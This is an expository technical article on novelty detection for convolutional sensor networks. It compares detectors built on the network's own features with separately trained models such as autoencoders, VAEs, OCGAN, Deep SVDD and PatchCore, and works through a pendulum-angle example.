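# Novelty detection in a convolutional network's own features, compared with separately learned latent models

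## What a novelty detector for a convolutional network has to do

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the examples used to train a model. For convolutional neural networks, the standard models for extracting information from images, the task usually comes up as a safety problem. For example, a network might measure a pendulum's angle from camera images, and a controller might use that angle to decide its next move. In *SAFE-OCC*, Pulsipher, Coutinho and colleagues (2022) trained networks to read the angle of a simulated pendulum. In a separate simulation, a controller steered a cart with a pole balanced on it, using a network's readings of the pole's angle. Both simulations stand in for industrial processes, and *SAFE-OCC* compares such a network with the instruments it would work alongside there. Engineers typically design a thermocouple or a flow meter to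 return an error signal when it malfunctions, so that an operator can step in. The network has no such signal. If fog hides the pendulum or a coat covers the lens, the network still returns an angle in the same format as a good reading, and the controller acts on it.

A novelty detector supplies the missing error signal by raising an alarm when an image is unlike the training data. Its input is the image or something computed from it. The sensor network is the network whose predictions the detector guards, and it can output either a measurement, such as an angle, or a class, such as "pedestrian".

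### From image to angle

A greyscale frame is a grid of brightness values. The first layer of the network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across it. At each position the layer multiplies the nine weights of a 3-by-3 filter by the nine pixels underneath and adds up the products. Take a filter whose three rows each read −1, 0, 1, and a bright rod (pixel value 1) on a dark background (pixel value 0). At the rod's left edge each row of pixels reads 0, 1, 1, so each row contributes 1 and the total is 3. At the right edge the rows read 1, 1, 0 and the total is −3. Inside the rod, and on the empty background, the total is 0. The grid of totals for all positions is the filter's feature map, and this particular map records where dark turns to bright from left to right. For a filter U and an image V with one channel, the value of the feature map Ψ at position (a, b) is

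Ψ(a, b) = Σₛ Σₜ U(s, t) · V(a + s, b + t),

where s and t each run over −1, 0 and 1. A colour image adds a further sum over its channels.

A layer has many filters, so one image produces a stack of feature maps. An activation function is then applied to every value in the stack. The popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the 3 at the left edge stays and the −3 at the right edge becomes 0. The next step is pooling. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 window, which halves the height and width of each map and makes the result less sensitive to small movements of the rod. Convolution, activation and pooling form a block, and each block works on the output of the one before. The pendulum network of Pulsipher and colleagues has four blocks, which would reduce a 64-by-64 frame to a stack of 4-by-4 maps. Filters in the early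 blocks respond to edges and colours, and those in the deep blocks respond to larger and more specific shapes.

After the last block, the network joins the remaining maps into one long vector, and a few ordinary dense layers, called the prediction head, convert that vector into the output. For the pendulum, the output is the sine and cosine of the angle. Training adjusts all the weights, in both the filters and the head, to minimize the squared error over a set of labelled images. Images outside that set don't enter the calculation, so nothing in training ensures that the output is accurate for them. Developers can widen the set with artificially blurred, shifted or spattered copies of the training images, which helps, but Pulsipher and colleagues concede that developers usually can't account for every disturbance a process might meet.

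### How an image can be novel

A novel input is one unlike the sensor network's training data. Much of the literature calls such inputs "out-of-distribution" instead. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, treats novelty detection, anomaly detection, outlier detection and open-set recognition as closely related, while some authors use "novelty" only for new classes. It is more useful to ask how an image came to differ from the training data than which term applies to it.

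Sometimes the scene is familiar and only its appearance has changed, as with fog or an out-of-focus lens. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of images p(x) changes while the relation p(y|x) between an image and its correct answer stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, trace it to faults (such as blurred cameras and degrading sensor mounts), weather beyond what the designers planned for, gaps in data collection, and use in the wrong place, such as driving a car built for American roads in Britain. These images still have a correct answer, and the network may well give it.

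An image can also contain an object or class that the training data lacked. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network that learned to label street scenes from a dataset with no class for dogs. Any label the network assigns to those pixels is wrong, because it has no label for dogs. A network that measures a quantity can still be accurate when an unfamiliar object appears. When a hand is in front of the pendulum, the pendulum still has an angle, and the network's reading may be good or bad depending on how much the hand covers.

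Finally, the input may be adversarial, meaning a normal image deliberately changed in ways that make the network fail with high confidence. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. They can also be physical. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines painted on a road so that a network takes them for a lane marking. They warn that adversarial inputs are likely to fool general-purpose detectors as well.

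The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Image denoising or a backup camera may make a foggy frame usable, but neither helps with the dog. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also separates families of change within each kind, since one may call for cleaning the image, another for discarding it and another for retraining the network.

The definition of novelty also affects how to read published results. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining detectors, describes the usual convention, in which only new classes count as novel. A foggy picture of a known class counts as normal because the classifier should cope with it. Benchmarks distinguish "near" novelties, which differ from the training images only in their class, from "far" ones, which also look different and are easier to catch. This convention is sensible for a photo classifier, but for the pendulum,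 which has no classes, it would exclude most of the failures that a control engineer worries about. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work for a camera used as a measuring instrument.

Even within one kind of novelty, the boundary between familiar and novel images is vague. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 test set in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The images at 80.4% are visibly different from the originals, but the classifier still gets four out of five right, so they could reasonably be counted as novel or familiar. Anyone who builds a test set has to decide where novelty begins, and that choice affects every result measured on it.

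### Learning from normal examples alone

A detector's developer has thousands of normal images from the sensor network's own training set, but few or no examples of what will go wrong. An ordinary two-class classifier trained with added foggy and blurred frames would only learn to separate clear frames from those particular faults. It could put an image of a spider on the lens in either class. Hodge and colleagues likewise argue that engineers of safety-critical systems in general may be unable to anticipate novel inputs, so it is useful to draw a boundary around the normal data.

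A one-class model draws that boundary. It is fitted only to normal examples, and it converts a vector of numbers describing an image into a single novelty score, which rises as the image gets further from the normal examples. (Some one-class models return a similarity instead, which falls, so its sign has to be reversed.) A score above a threshold triggers an alarm. One of the simplest one-class models averages the training vectors and scores a new image by its vector's distance from that average.

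Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use a version that is only slightly more complicated. Their sensor network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. For each training image, they compute the brightness, the saturation, the entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They then fit a distribution to each property and reject any new image with a value in the extreme tails. The monitor reacts to fog even though it was fitted without any foggy images, because fog changes those properties.

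### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives these invented scores to 25 test images:

| Test images | Novelty scores |
|---|---|
| 20 normal | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 18, 19, 21, 23, 25, 28, 31, 35, 42, 66 |
| 5 novel | 12, 38, 70, 81, 90 |

With a threshold of 50, the detector flags one of the 20 normal images, which has a score of 66. The false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector flags as novel, is therefore 5%. For a camera that takes 30 frames a second, that would mean 90 false alarms a minute.

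FPR95 is the share of novel inputs accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. A threshold of 50 accepts exactly 19 of the 20 normal images. It also accepts two of the five novel images, those with scores of 12 and 38, so FPR95 is 40%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", because papers using this measure count a normal input as the positive case. Ferreira and colleagues instead report the share of novel inputs caught at the same threshold, which would be 60% here.

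Lowering the threshold to 36 would catch the novel image at 38, but the normal image at 42 would then also set off the alarm, doubling the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the detector without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random normal one. The table contains 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs. The novel image at 12 outscores 7 normal images, the one at 38 outscores 18, and the remaining three outscore all 20. That makes 7 + 18 + 60 = 85 pairs, or an AUROC of 85%, compared with 50% for chance. At the original threshold, the detector still misses two of the five novel images, and its false-alarm rate is already too high for a control room.

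### Unfamiliar input or wrong prediction

These measures require every test image to be labeled normal or novel, but the operator of the pendulum cares whether the predicted angle is wrong. Guérin and colleagues define a network's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct, and they argue that a monitor should reject any input outside that scope, whether or not it is familiar. A predicted measurement, such as an angle, is always off by some amount, so one must first choose how much error to tolerate.

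Detecting novel images is different from detecting images that the network misreads. A network can read a novel image well. The pendulum network that Pulsipher and colleagues trained on clean frames had a mean error of 0.165 on blurred images, compared with 1.092 on images with blockages. A network can also misread an ordinary image, which a novelty detector is not designed to flag.

To see how much the second problem matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector. On 27 test sets and two network designs, they used the true labels to reject every novel image and accept every normal one, then measured the share of the network's prediction errors that this detector caught. When the novel images came from new classes, the median share was below 93%, so in at least half the cases more than 7% of the errors got through. The results were worse for altered and adversarial images.

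The exact ceiling depends on the mix of novel and normal images in the test. If a test has 10,000 of each, the network necessarily misclassifies all the novel images. If it also gets 750 normal ones wrong, the ceiling is 10,000 out of 10,750 errors, or 93%. Where novel images are rare, as one hopes they are in a working plant, errors on normal images make up a larger share of the total and the ceiling is lower.

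Dario and colleagues measured the opposite error, the rejection of good readings. They compared their check on four image properties with a monitor that uses values from the runway network's last layer before the output. In simulated heavy fog, the network made errors on 29.3% of images. The image check let through errors on 1.2% of images, but it rejected 66.6% of all images even though the network had read them correctly. The monitor wrongly rejected only 9.0% but let through errors on 21.3%. On the uncorrupted test images, the two caught almost the same share of errors, but the image check wrongly rejected more than twice as many good readings (15.0% of images against 6.6%).

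These figures do not rank the two monitors in general, because nobody set them to equal false-alarm rates, but they do show that a monitor's rating depends heavily on what it is meant to detect. Every frame in the fog test was foggy, so the image check was nearly flawless at detecting unfamiliar input, yet it made the system almost unusable when treated as a detector of errors. Dario and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that such corruptions are rare. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) leans towards the view that, for many applications, a network that keeps working under mild changes is better than one that stops.

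Prediction error seems the better standard for judging a finished detector, since wrong angles do the damage. But in practice one has to fit the detector to unfamiliarity, because the training set contains many normal images and hardly any failures. The two approaches can be partly combined. Guérin and colleagues removed the few training images that the network misclassified (127 of 50,000 for one network) before fitting a simple detector. This took almost no extra effort and slightly raised the average share of errors caught, from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

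### Where to look for novelty

A one-class model needs a representation in which normal images are close together and novel ones are far from them. Raw pixels work poorly because a small swing of the pendulum changes many pixels a lot, while a thin haze changes each pixel only slightly. A normal frame can therefore be farther from other normal frames in pixel distance than a hazy frame is.

The detector can use the sensor network's own features, which are the activations the network computes anyway while making its prediction. It reads them from a chosen layer, called the monitored layer. A developer can instead train a separate latent model on the same normal images. The usual example is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. The detector scores either the code or the reconstruction error. A developer can also take features from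 a general network that someone else has trained on a large collection of photographs.

Pulsipher and colleagues chose the network's own features because the prediction depends on them. Hodge and colleagues describe a trade-off between "filters", which detect novelty using the model's own features, and "wrappers", which are secondary algorithms placed around the model. A filter is efficient because it needs only one algorithm, but its performance is tightly coupled to that of the network it monitors. The choice depends on this coupling, which can spare the operator alarms about changes that do not affect the angle but can also make the detector miss whatever the sensor network failed to register.

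## Building a separate space: autoencoders, generative models and pretrained features

A separate latent model usually shares only its training images with the sensor network. It can therefore react to changes that the sensor network's layers filter out, but it is a second network to train, store and run. With only normal images to train on, the developer has to pick a substitute task, such as copying them or estimating how probable they are, and hope that the model does this task badly on novel images. Most of the known failures of these detectors come from novel images on which the model does the task well.

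### Autoencoders

The most common substitute task is copying. An autoencoder has an encoder g, which turns an image x of n pixels into a code y = g(x) of d numbers, and a decoder h, which turns the code back into an image x̂ = h(y). Training adjusts both to minimise the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images:

L(x, x̂) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

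After training, the same quantity serves as the novelty score. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives the example of a network that learns to compress the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into 64 numbers and is then given a picture of a shoe. Digits have a lot in common, so 64 numbers can describe them well, and the hope is that a code learned from digits cannot describe a shoe.

The size of an autoencoder's code is hard to choose. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) describes the two extremes. An autoencoder that doesn't compress its input can learn to copy any image, including novel ones, while one that compresses too much minimizes its error by returning the average training image for every input. The right size is somewhere in between, but the developer has no novel images to help find it.

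In practice, a code only slightly too large can make the detector useless. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained autoencoders on a single digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used the other nine digits as novelties. For an autoencoder trained on the digit 2, FPR95 was 47% with a code of 4 numbers, 96% with 8 and 100% with 16.

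### A novel point that reconstructs perfectly

A camera with two pixels is enough to show what goes wrong. Let each pixel's value be its brightness above or below its own average, and suppose that the two pixels normally brighten and darken almost together. The four training frames are (4, 6), (6, 4), (−4, −6) and (−6, −4). If the code is a single number, the linear autoencoder with the lowest error on these frames is

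y = (x₁ + x₂)/2, x̂ = (y, y).

Every reconstruction lies on the diagonal, where both pixels are equal. The frame (4, 6) has the code 5 and the reconstruction (5, 5), so its error is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. The other three training frames also have an error of 1.

Suppose one pixel brightens while the other darkens, giving (5, −5). The code is 0, the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 25, so any sensible threshold would flag this frame. But if someone switches on a lamp and both pixels brighten by 60, giving (60, 60), the code is 60, the reconstruction is also (60, 60) and the error is 0. The detector therefore rates this frame as more normal than any training frame, even though the nearest one is about 78 units away.

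Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this happens with every linear autoencoder that has reached its optimum. Such an autoencoder projects its input onto the d directions in which the training data vary most, called the principal components. Let the columns of V be those directions. For any point a = cVᵀ in the space they span, the reconstruction is

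aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The vector c can be as long as one likes, so a can be as far from the training data as one likes and still have zero error.

Autoencoders with ReLU activations are nonlinear, but they can behave linearly beyond the edge of the training data, where no further units switch on or off. Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 100 points from a single two-dimensional cloud. It reconstructed some points far outside the cloud better than much of the cloud. Sigmoid activations, which flatten for large inputs, mostly avoided this problem, but when the data formed two clusters, the reconstruction error was low in a band between the clusters.

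For images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with a code of two numbers, then decoded points from across the code space. One decoded image resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. This shows that blind spots exist, but not how often a real fault would fall into one. The decoder produced the image, which makes a good reconstruction more likely. They also report that blind spots depend on the random seed and the choice of digits, and that some vanish after one pass through the training data and return after the next. They recommend searching a trained autoencoder for blind spots before relying on it, using a grid if the code is small and gradient descent if it is large.

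Novel natural images can also go undetected. Denouden and colleagues trained an autoencoder on zeros, and it reconstructed some other digits better than it did about half of the zeros in the test set. Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019), in *OCGAN*, trained one on eights and found that it reproduced ones, fives, sixes and nines well. They explain that a code rich enough for a complicated shape can also describe simpler ones. When they moved in small steps between the codes of two eights, some of the decoded images looked like ones.

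### Adding a distance between codes

The lamp fools the reconstruction error, but its code is plainly abnormal. The training codes are 5, 5, −5 and −5, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, so a code of 60 is 12 standard deviations out. Denouden and colleagues therefore add the Mahalanobis distance D, which measures how many standard deviations a code is from the mean of the training codes and allows for correlations between the code's numbers:

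novelty score = α · D(g(x)) + β · L(x, x̂).

The weights α and β put the two parts on a common scale. Each is one divided by the standard deviation of its part on held-out normal images. Both parts are necessary. For example, the frame (5, −5) has a code of 0, which is the mean of the training codes, so only the reconstruction error can detect it.

In the MNIST experiments, the combined score lowered FPR95 for eight of the ten digits. For the digit 8 it fell from 99.8% to 62.5%, but for the digit 5 it rose from 27.2% to 65.6%. The average over the ten digits fell from 42% to 31%, which still leaves almost a third of the wrong digits undetected. The comparison somewhat favors reconstruction error, because Denouden and colleagues used the code size that suited it best for each digit. The combined score also depends less on the code size, which may be the more useful result. For the digit 2,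 its FPR95 stayed between 26% and 34% for codes of 4 to 64 numbers, whereas reconstruction error alone became useless over the same range.

Distance from the mean makes most sense when the normal codes form one cloud. When they form a more complicated shape, a detector can instead measure the distance to the nearest training codes. Denouden and colleagues describe an earlier detector of this kind as effective but too computationally demanding for many applications, because it searches the training set for every new image. Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances between codes can fully solve the problem, since a novel image can land where the codes of two normal classes meet.

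### Variational autoencoders and likelihood

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, gives the code space a fixed shape during training. For each number in the code, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training draws a code z from the resulting distribution q(z|x), decodes it, and minimises

loss(x) = E[−log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the reconstruction error in probabilistic form. If the decoder assumes Gaussian pixel noise of fixed width, it is the squared error up to a scale and a constant. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior p(z), normally a standard normal distribution. In that case it equals

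½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

summed over the numbers in the code. A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the loss, while one with μ = 12 and σ = 1 adds 72. The codes of normal images therefore gather near the origin, and a code as extreme as the lamp's would be expensive.

A detector can use either term as its novelty score, or the whole loss. The whole loss has a theoretical attraction, because it is an upper bound on −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density (the likelihood) that the model assigns to the image. A good model of normal images ought to give novel ones a low likelihood. Other generative models compute the likelihood exactly. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the preceding ones. Glow, a "flow" model, uses an invertible network f to turn an image into a vector with a simple distribution, so that

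log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term, called the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that generative models can assign a higher likelihood to novel images than to images like those they were trained on. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where lower means more likely. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. VAEs and PixelCNN showed the same pattern, and averaging five Glow models did not help. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images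 a higher likelihood than house numbers.

The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues offer has to do with spread. Suppose a model of a single pixel is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², and it meets novel data with the same mean but variance s². The average log-likelihood of the novel data is

−½ ln(2πσ²) − s²/(2σ²),

which rises as s² falls. Novel data that vary less than the training data sit closer to the peak of the distribution, so the model finds them likelier. Nalisnick and colleagues derive a similar result for a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for all images. House numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance in all three colour channels, so the formula predicts their higher likelihood.

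The derivation is a local approximation and does not cover every generative model, but it predicts that greying an image, which pulls its pixel values towards the middle of the range, should raise its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues found that it did, and that images of one constant colour scored higher still. This is worrying for a camera in a plant, because fog also reduces contrast. Nalisnick and colleagues did not test fog, but a foggy pendulum frame could plausibly score as more normal than a clear one, so a developer should test the likelihood score on hazy frames before relying on it.

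Likelihood sometimes works well. In Perera and colleagues' MNIST tests, with one digit as normal and the rest as novel, a VAE reached an average AUROC of 97.0%. Nalisnick and colleagues also cite work from around the same time that improved detection by combining several models' likelihoods in a different way or by including outliers in training. But training on outliers gives up the advantage of learning from normal images alone, and it requires some guess about what the novel images will look like.

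### Adversarial models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random codes into images, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones. AnoGAN, an early GAN-based detector, scores a test image by searching for the code whose generated image matches it best. It runs a new gradient descent search for every test image, which is slow for a live camera.

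Perera and colleagues designed OCGAN to repair the weakness they had found in autoencoders. If every possible code decodes to an eight, then a one must come back as an eight, with a large error. OCGAN starts with an autoencoder that learns to remove noise from images. A tanh function at the end of the encoder keeps each number in the code between −1 and 1, so the code space is a box with no distant regions like the one the lamp reached. Three further networks then shape the contents of the box:

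- A latent discriminator learns to distinguish the codes of real images from random points in the box. The encoder learns to defeat it, which spreads the normal codes evenly through the box.
- A visual discriminator compares real images with images decoded from random points. The decoder learns to defeat it, so that random points also decode to normal-looking images.
- A classifier helps to find the places where this fails. Gradient steps move random codes towards points whose decoded images look abnormal, and the decoder then trains on those points.

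At test time OCGAN needs only the autoencoder, and the novelty score is again the reconstruction error. In Perera and colleagues' ablation on MNIST, the autoencoder alone reached an average AUROC of 95.7%. Adding the latent discriminator raised this to 95.9%, the visual discriminator to 97.1%, and the search for abnormal codes to 97.5%, the full model's result. Although the plain autoencoder accounted for most of the final AUROC, the additional training removed over 40% of its shortfall from 100%.

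On CIFAR-10 the average was 65.7%, and for cars it was 53.1%, hardly better than chance. Perera and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 shows objects in varied settings, while their other datasets contain well-aligned objects without backgrounds. Images from a fixed camera pointed at a pendulum are closer to the easier datasets in this respect. But all these tests used other classes of object as novelties, not fog or blur.

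### Deep SVDD and its collapse

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which Ruff and colleagues introduced, has no decoder at all. A network φ with weights W maps each image to a vector, and training pulls the vectors of normal images towards a fixed centre c:

minimise over W: (1/N) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖².

Here N is the number of training images, and the second sum, over the layers, is a standard penalty on large weights. The novelty score is the squared distance ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². To map normal images close to c, the network has to extract the features they have in common, and an image without those features should be mapped further away. A variant also learns the radius of a sphere around c and lets a chosen share of the training images fall outside it.

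However, the network can satisfy this objective with an output that doesn't depend on the image. Suppose its last layer computes Az + b, where z is the previous layer's output. If A = 0 and b = c, the output is c for every image, and the first sum reaches its minimum of zero. The clear frame, the foggy frame and the spider on the lens then all have a novelty score of 0. Ruff and colleagues call this "hypersphere collapse".

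To prevent it, Ruff and colleagues remove the bias terms b from every layer. They also advise against activation functions with a nonzero bound, since a unit stuck at that bound outputs a constant and so acts as a bias. The centre must stay fixed during training and must differ from the output of a network whose weights are all zero. They set it to the network's average output on the training data before this training begins.

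Later work relaxes these restrictions. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two penalties that allow bias terms again, one based on injected noise and the other on keeping the outputs within each training batch from becoming too similar. However, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls protection against collapse a recurring question for the whole family of methods, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse first among the deficiencies of the original Deep SVDD. It adds that the centre and radius come from rules of thumb and can be far from the best solution.

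When it doesn't collapse, Deep SVDD compares well with an autoencoder. Ruff and colleagues gave both the same encoder design, and Deep SVDD had the higher AUROC for all ten MNIST digits and nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For the digit 8, Deep SVDD scored 93.9% and the autoencoder 86.5%. On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD averaged only about 65%, and for frogs it scored 67.7%, below the 74.9% of a classical density estimate on compressed pixels. Ruff and colleagues suggest that frog pictures resemble each other in their overall colours, which local filters may not capture well. They also tested adversarial images of stop signs, where Deep SVDD scored 80.3% and the autoencoder 79.1%. That difference means little because the test had only 20 adversarial images and scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points between training runs.

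### Borrowed features

The poor results on CIFAR-10 suggest that 5,000 pictures of frogs are not enough to teach a network what distinguishes a frog from a horse. Pretrained features draw on a much larger collection, such as the everyday photographs in ImageNet. The developer freezes the weights of an ImageNet classifier, passes the normal images through it once, and fits a one-class model to the resulting activations.

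PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) presented in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, is a well-known method of this kind. It looks for defects in manufactured parts and works as follows:

1. Each normal image goes through the frozen network, and PatchCore reads the feature maps from the middle of the network. Early layers have little context, while the last layers have low resolution and are specialised for ImageNet's classes.
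2. At each position, the values across all the feature maps form a vector that describes one patch of the image. PatchCore averages each vector with its neighbours in a 3-by-3 window to make it less sensitive to small movements.
3. The patch vectors from all the normal images go into a memory bank. PatchCore then thins the bank by repeatedly keeping the vector furthest from those it has already kept, so that even rare kinds of normal patch remain represented.
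4. For a new image, PatchCore finds the distance from each patch vector to its nearest neighbour in the bank. The largest of these distances, with an adjustment for how isolated that neighbour is, becomes the novelty score.

One strange patch is therefore enough to raise the alarm, and the map of patch distances shows the operator where it is. PatchCore compares each patch with the entire bank, so the objects need not line up. PaDiM, a related method, compares each patch only with normal patches from the same position, which makes it less suitable for a swinging rod. PatchCore, however, may accept a familiar-looking patch in the wrong place.

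Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore on MVTec AD, a benchmark of 15 types of product and material with defects such as scratches, burns and broken glass. With 1% of its memory bank, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 99.0%, compared with 95.3% for PaDiM in its standard form. In locating defective pixels, PatchCore scored 98.0%, compared with 87% for an autoencoder, which is a reconstruction method. With a quarter of the bank, PatchCore misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images, but Roth and colleagues chose the classification threshold using the test labels, which a factory would not have.

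PatchCore is still in use. *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (2025) builds on it for medical images. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a system in which a person corrects the memory bank. That paper keeps WideResNet-50, the ImageNet network that Roth and colleagues used, but averages the distances to the nine nearest entries to reduce the influence of any unrepresentative one. It also reports that corrections help in product categories whose banks cover normal images too sparsely. Newer backbones such as vision transformers also produce a vector for each patch, so they could replace WideResNet-50 without changing the rest of the method.

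Roth and colleagues acknowledge that PatchCore is limited by how well the pretrained features transfer to the new images. The features also contain no information about the sensor network's task. PatchCore may give a scratch on the wall behind the pendulum the same novelty score as a scratch across the rod, although only the one on the rod is likely to affect the angle.

### What the second model costs

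| Detector | Training | Kept for use | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder or VAE | Encoder and decoder | Both networks | One pass through both |
| OCGAN | Autoencoder, two discriminators and a classifier | Autoencoder | One pass through the autoencoder |
| Deep SVDD | One network, often after an autoencoder | That network and the centre | One pass |
| PatchCore | None | Pretrained network and memory bank | One pass and a search of the bank |

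Training can take more compute than it appears to. Ruff and colleagues trained an autoencoder for 350 passes through the data, then initialized Deep SVDD with its encoder and trained for another 250. Once trained, Deep SVDD takes little compute to run because it stores no training images and needs only one pass through a fairly small network.

PatchCore needs no training, but its memory bank can be large. The 2026 implementation extracts 784 patch vectors from each image. MVTec AD has about 240 training images per product, which would give roughly 190,000 vectors. If each vector had 1,000 four-byte numbers, the full bank would take about 760 megabytes, and a bank with 1% of the vectors would take less than 8 megabytes.

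Thinning the bank also saves time. Roth and colleagues measured 0.6 seconds per image with the full bank and 0.17 seconds with 1% of it, including the pass through the pretrained network. The AUROC barely changed. The smaller bank allows about six images a second, which may be enough to inspect parts on a slow production line. To keep up with a camera that takes 30 frames a second, the detector would have to be five times faster or skip four out of every five frames.

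## Why use the network's own features, and when the argument holds

An autoencoder trained on clear pendulum frames learns to reproduce the whole frame, including the wall behind the rod. If someone hangs a poster on that wall, the reconstruction error may rise enough to trigger an alarm, even if the angle reading is still accurate. Pulsipher and colleagues make this objection to separate latent models in general. Because such a model's latent space is independent of the sensor network's features, they expect it to be too conservative, raising alarms for changes that hardly affect the reading. They also object to the computation needed to train a second deep network, which isn't required when the detector uses the sensor network's own features.

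The argument about computation is easy to accept, but they don't test the other argument, because their case studies don't include an autoencoder. The runway tests by Dario and colleagues give it some indirect support. Their check on image properties rejected far more good readings than their monitor on the network's last layer did, though the two weren't compared at the same false-alarm rate.

The mismatch can also cause missed alarms. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same dataset can learn different features, so an autoencoder may generalise differently from the network it monitors. For example, it might reconstruct hazy frames well while the sensor network produces wrong outputs for them.

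Because the autoencoder is independent of the sensor network, a separate team can build it, and it still works after the developer retrains the network. A detector on the network's own features needs refitting after retraining. Ferreira and colleagues consider monitors of the raw input effective when the operating conditions are clearly defined and the network is reliably correct within them. Otherwise they favour a monitor tailored to the network.

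Researchers had tried detecting novelty in classifiers' own features before Pulsipher and colleagues proposed it for sensors that output measurements. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes monitors that record the values in a network's hidden layers during training and compare new values with them.

### What unchanged features guarantee

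Split the sensor network at the monitored layer. Let φ(x) be the activations at that layer for an image x, and let h be everything after it, so that the prediction is

f(x) = h(φ(x)).

A detector that reads the same activations has the novelty score

s(x) = D(φ(x)),

where D can be any one-class model. Now suppose that a disturbance turns x into x′ but leaves the activations alone, so that φ(x′) = φ(x). Then

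s(x′) = D(φ(x′)) = D(φ(x)) = s(x),

f(x′) = h(φ(x′)) = h(φ(x)) = f(x).

If the poster changes none of the features, it changes neither the novelty score nor the predicted angle. Any disturbance that changes the angle must change at least one value in φ, and the detector also receives φ. A separate latent model doesn't guarantee this access, because its score comes from different weights and can stay the same while the angle changes.

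D can miss an anomaly even when the features contain a trace of it. D reduces the feature vector to one number, so very different vectors can have the same score. A small change in a feature can also have a large effect on the output. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 0.2 on normal images, and h multiplies it by 2 when computing the sine of the angle. A haze that raises the feature by 0.1 moves it by half a standard deviation, well within the normal range. The sine is then off by 0.2, which for an upright pendulum is an error of about 11 degrees.

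The guarantee also holds for a detector that reads raw pixels, since identical images always get identical predictions. Unlike raw pixels, the network's own features can leave out harmless changes, which is an advantage, but they can also leave out changes that matter.

### The correct answer can change while the features do not

Suppose the camera's mount slips, turning the camera by 10 degrees, and the pendulum swings by the same amount in the same direction. The rod looks the same in the frame, but the wall behind it now appears tilted. The network trained on images from a fixed camera, in which the wall gave no information about the angle, so its features may ignore the wall altogether. In that case φ(x′) = φ(x) and the prediction stays the same, but the true angle has changed by 10 degrees. Neither a lower threshold nor a better one-class model would help, because the detector's input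 has not changed. An autoencoder that reproduces the wall might catch the fault.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines this kind of failure formally. An "invariance-based adversarial example" is an image x′ with φ(x′) = φ(x) but o(x′) ≠ o(x), where o(x) is the correct answer for x. The definition applies at any layer, including the output.

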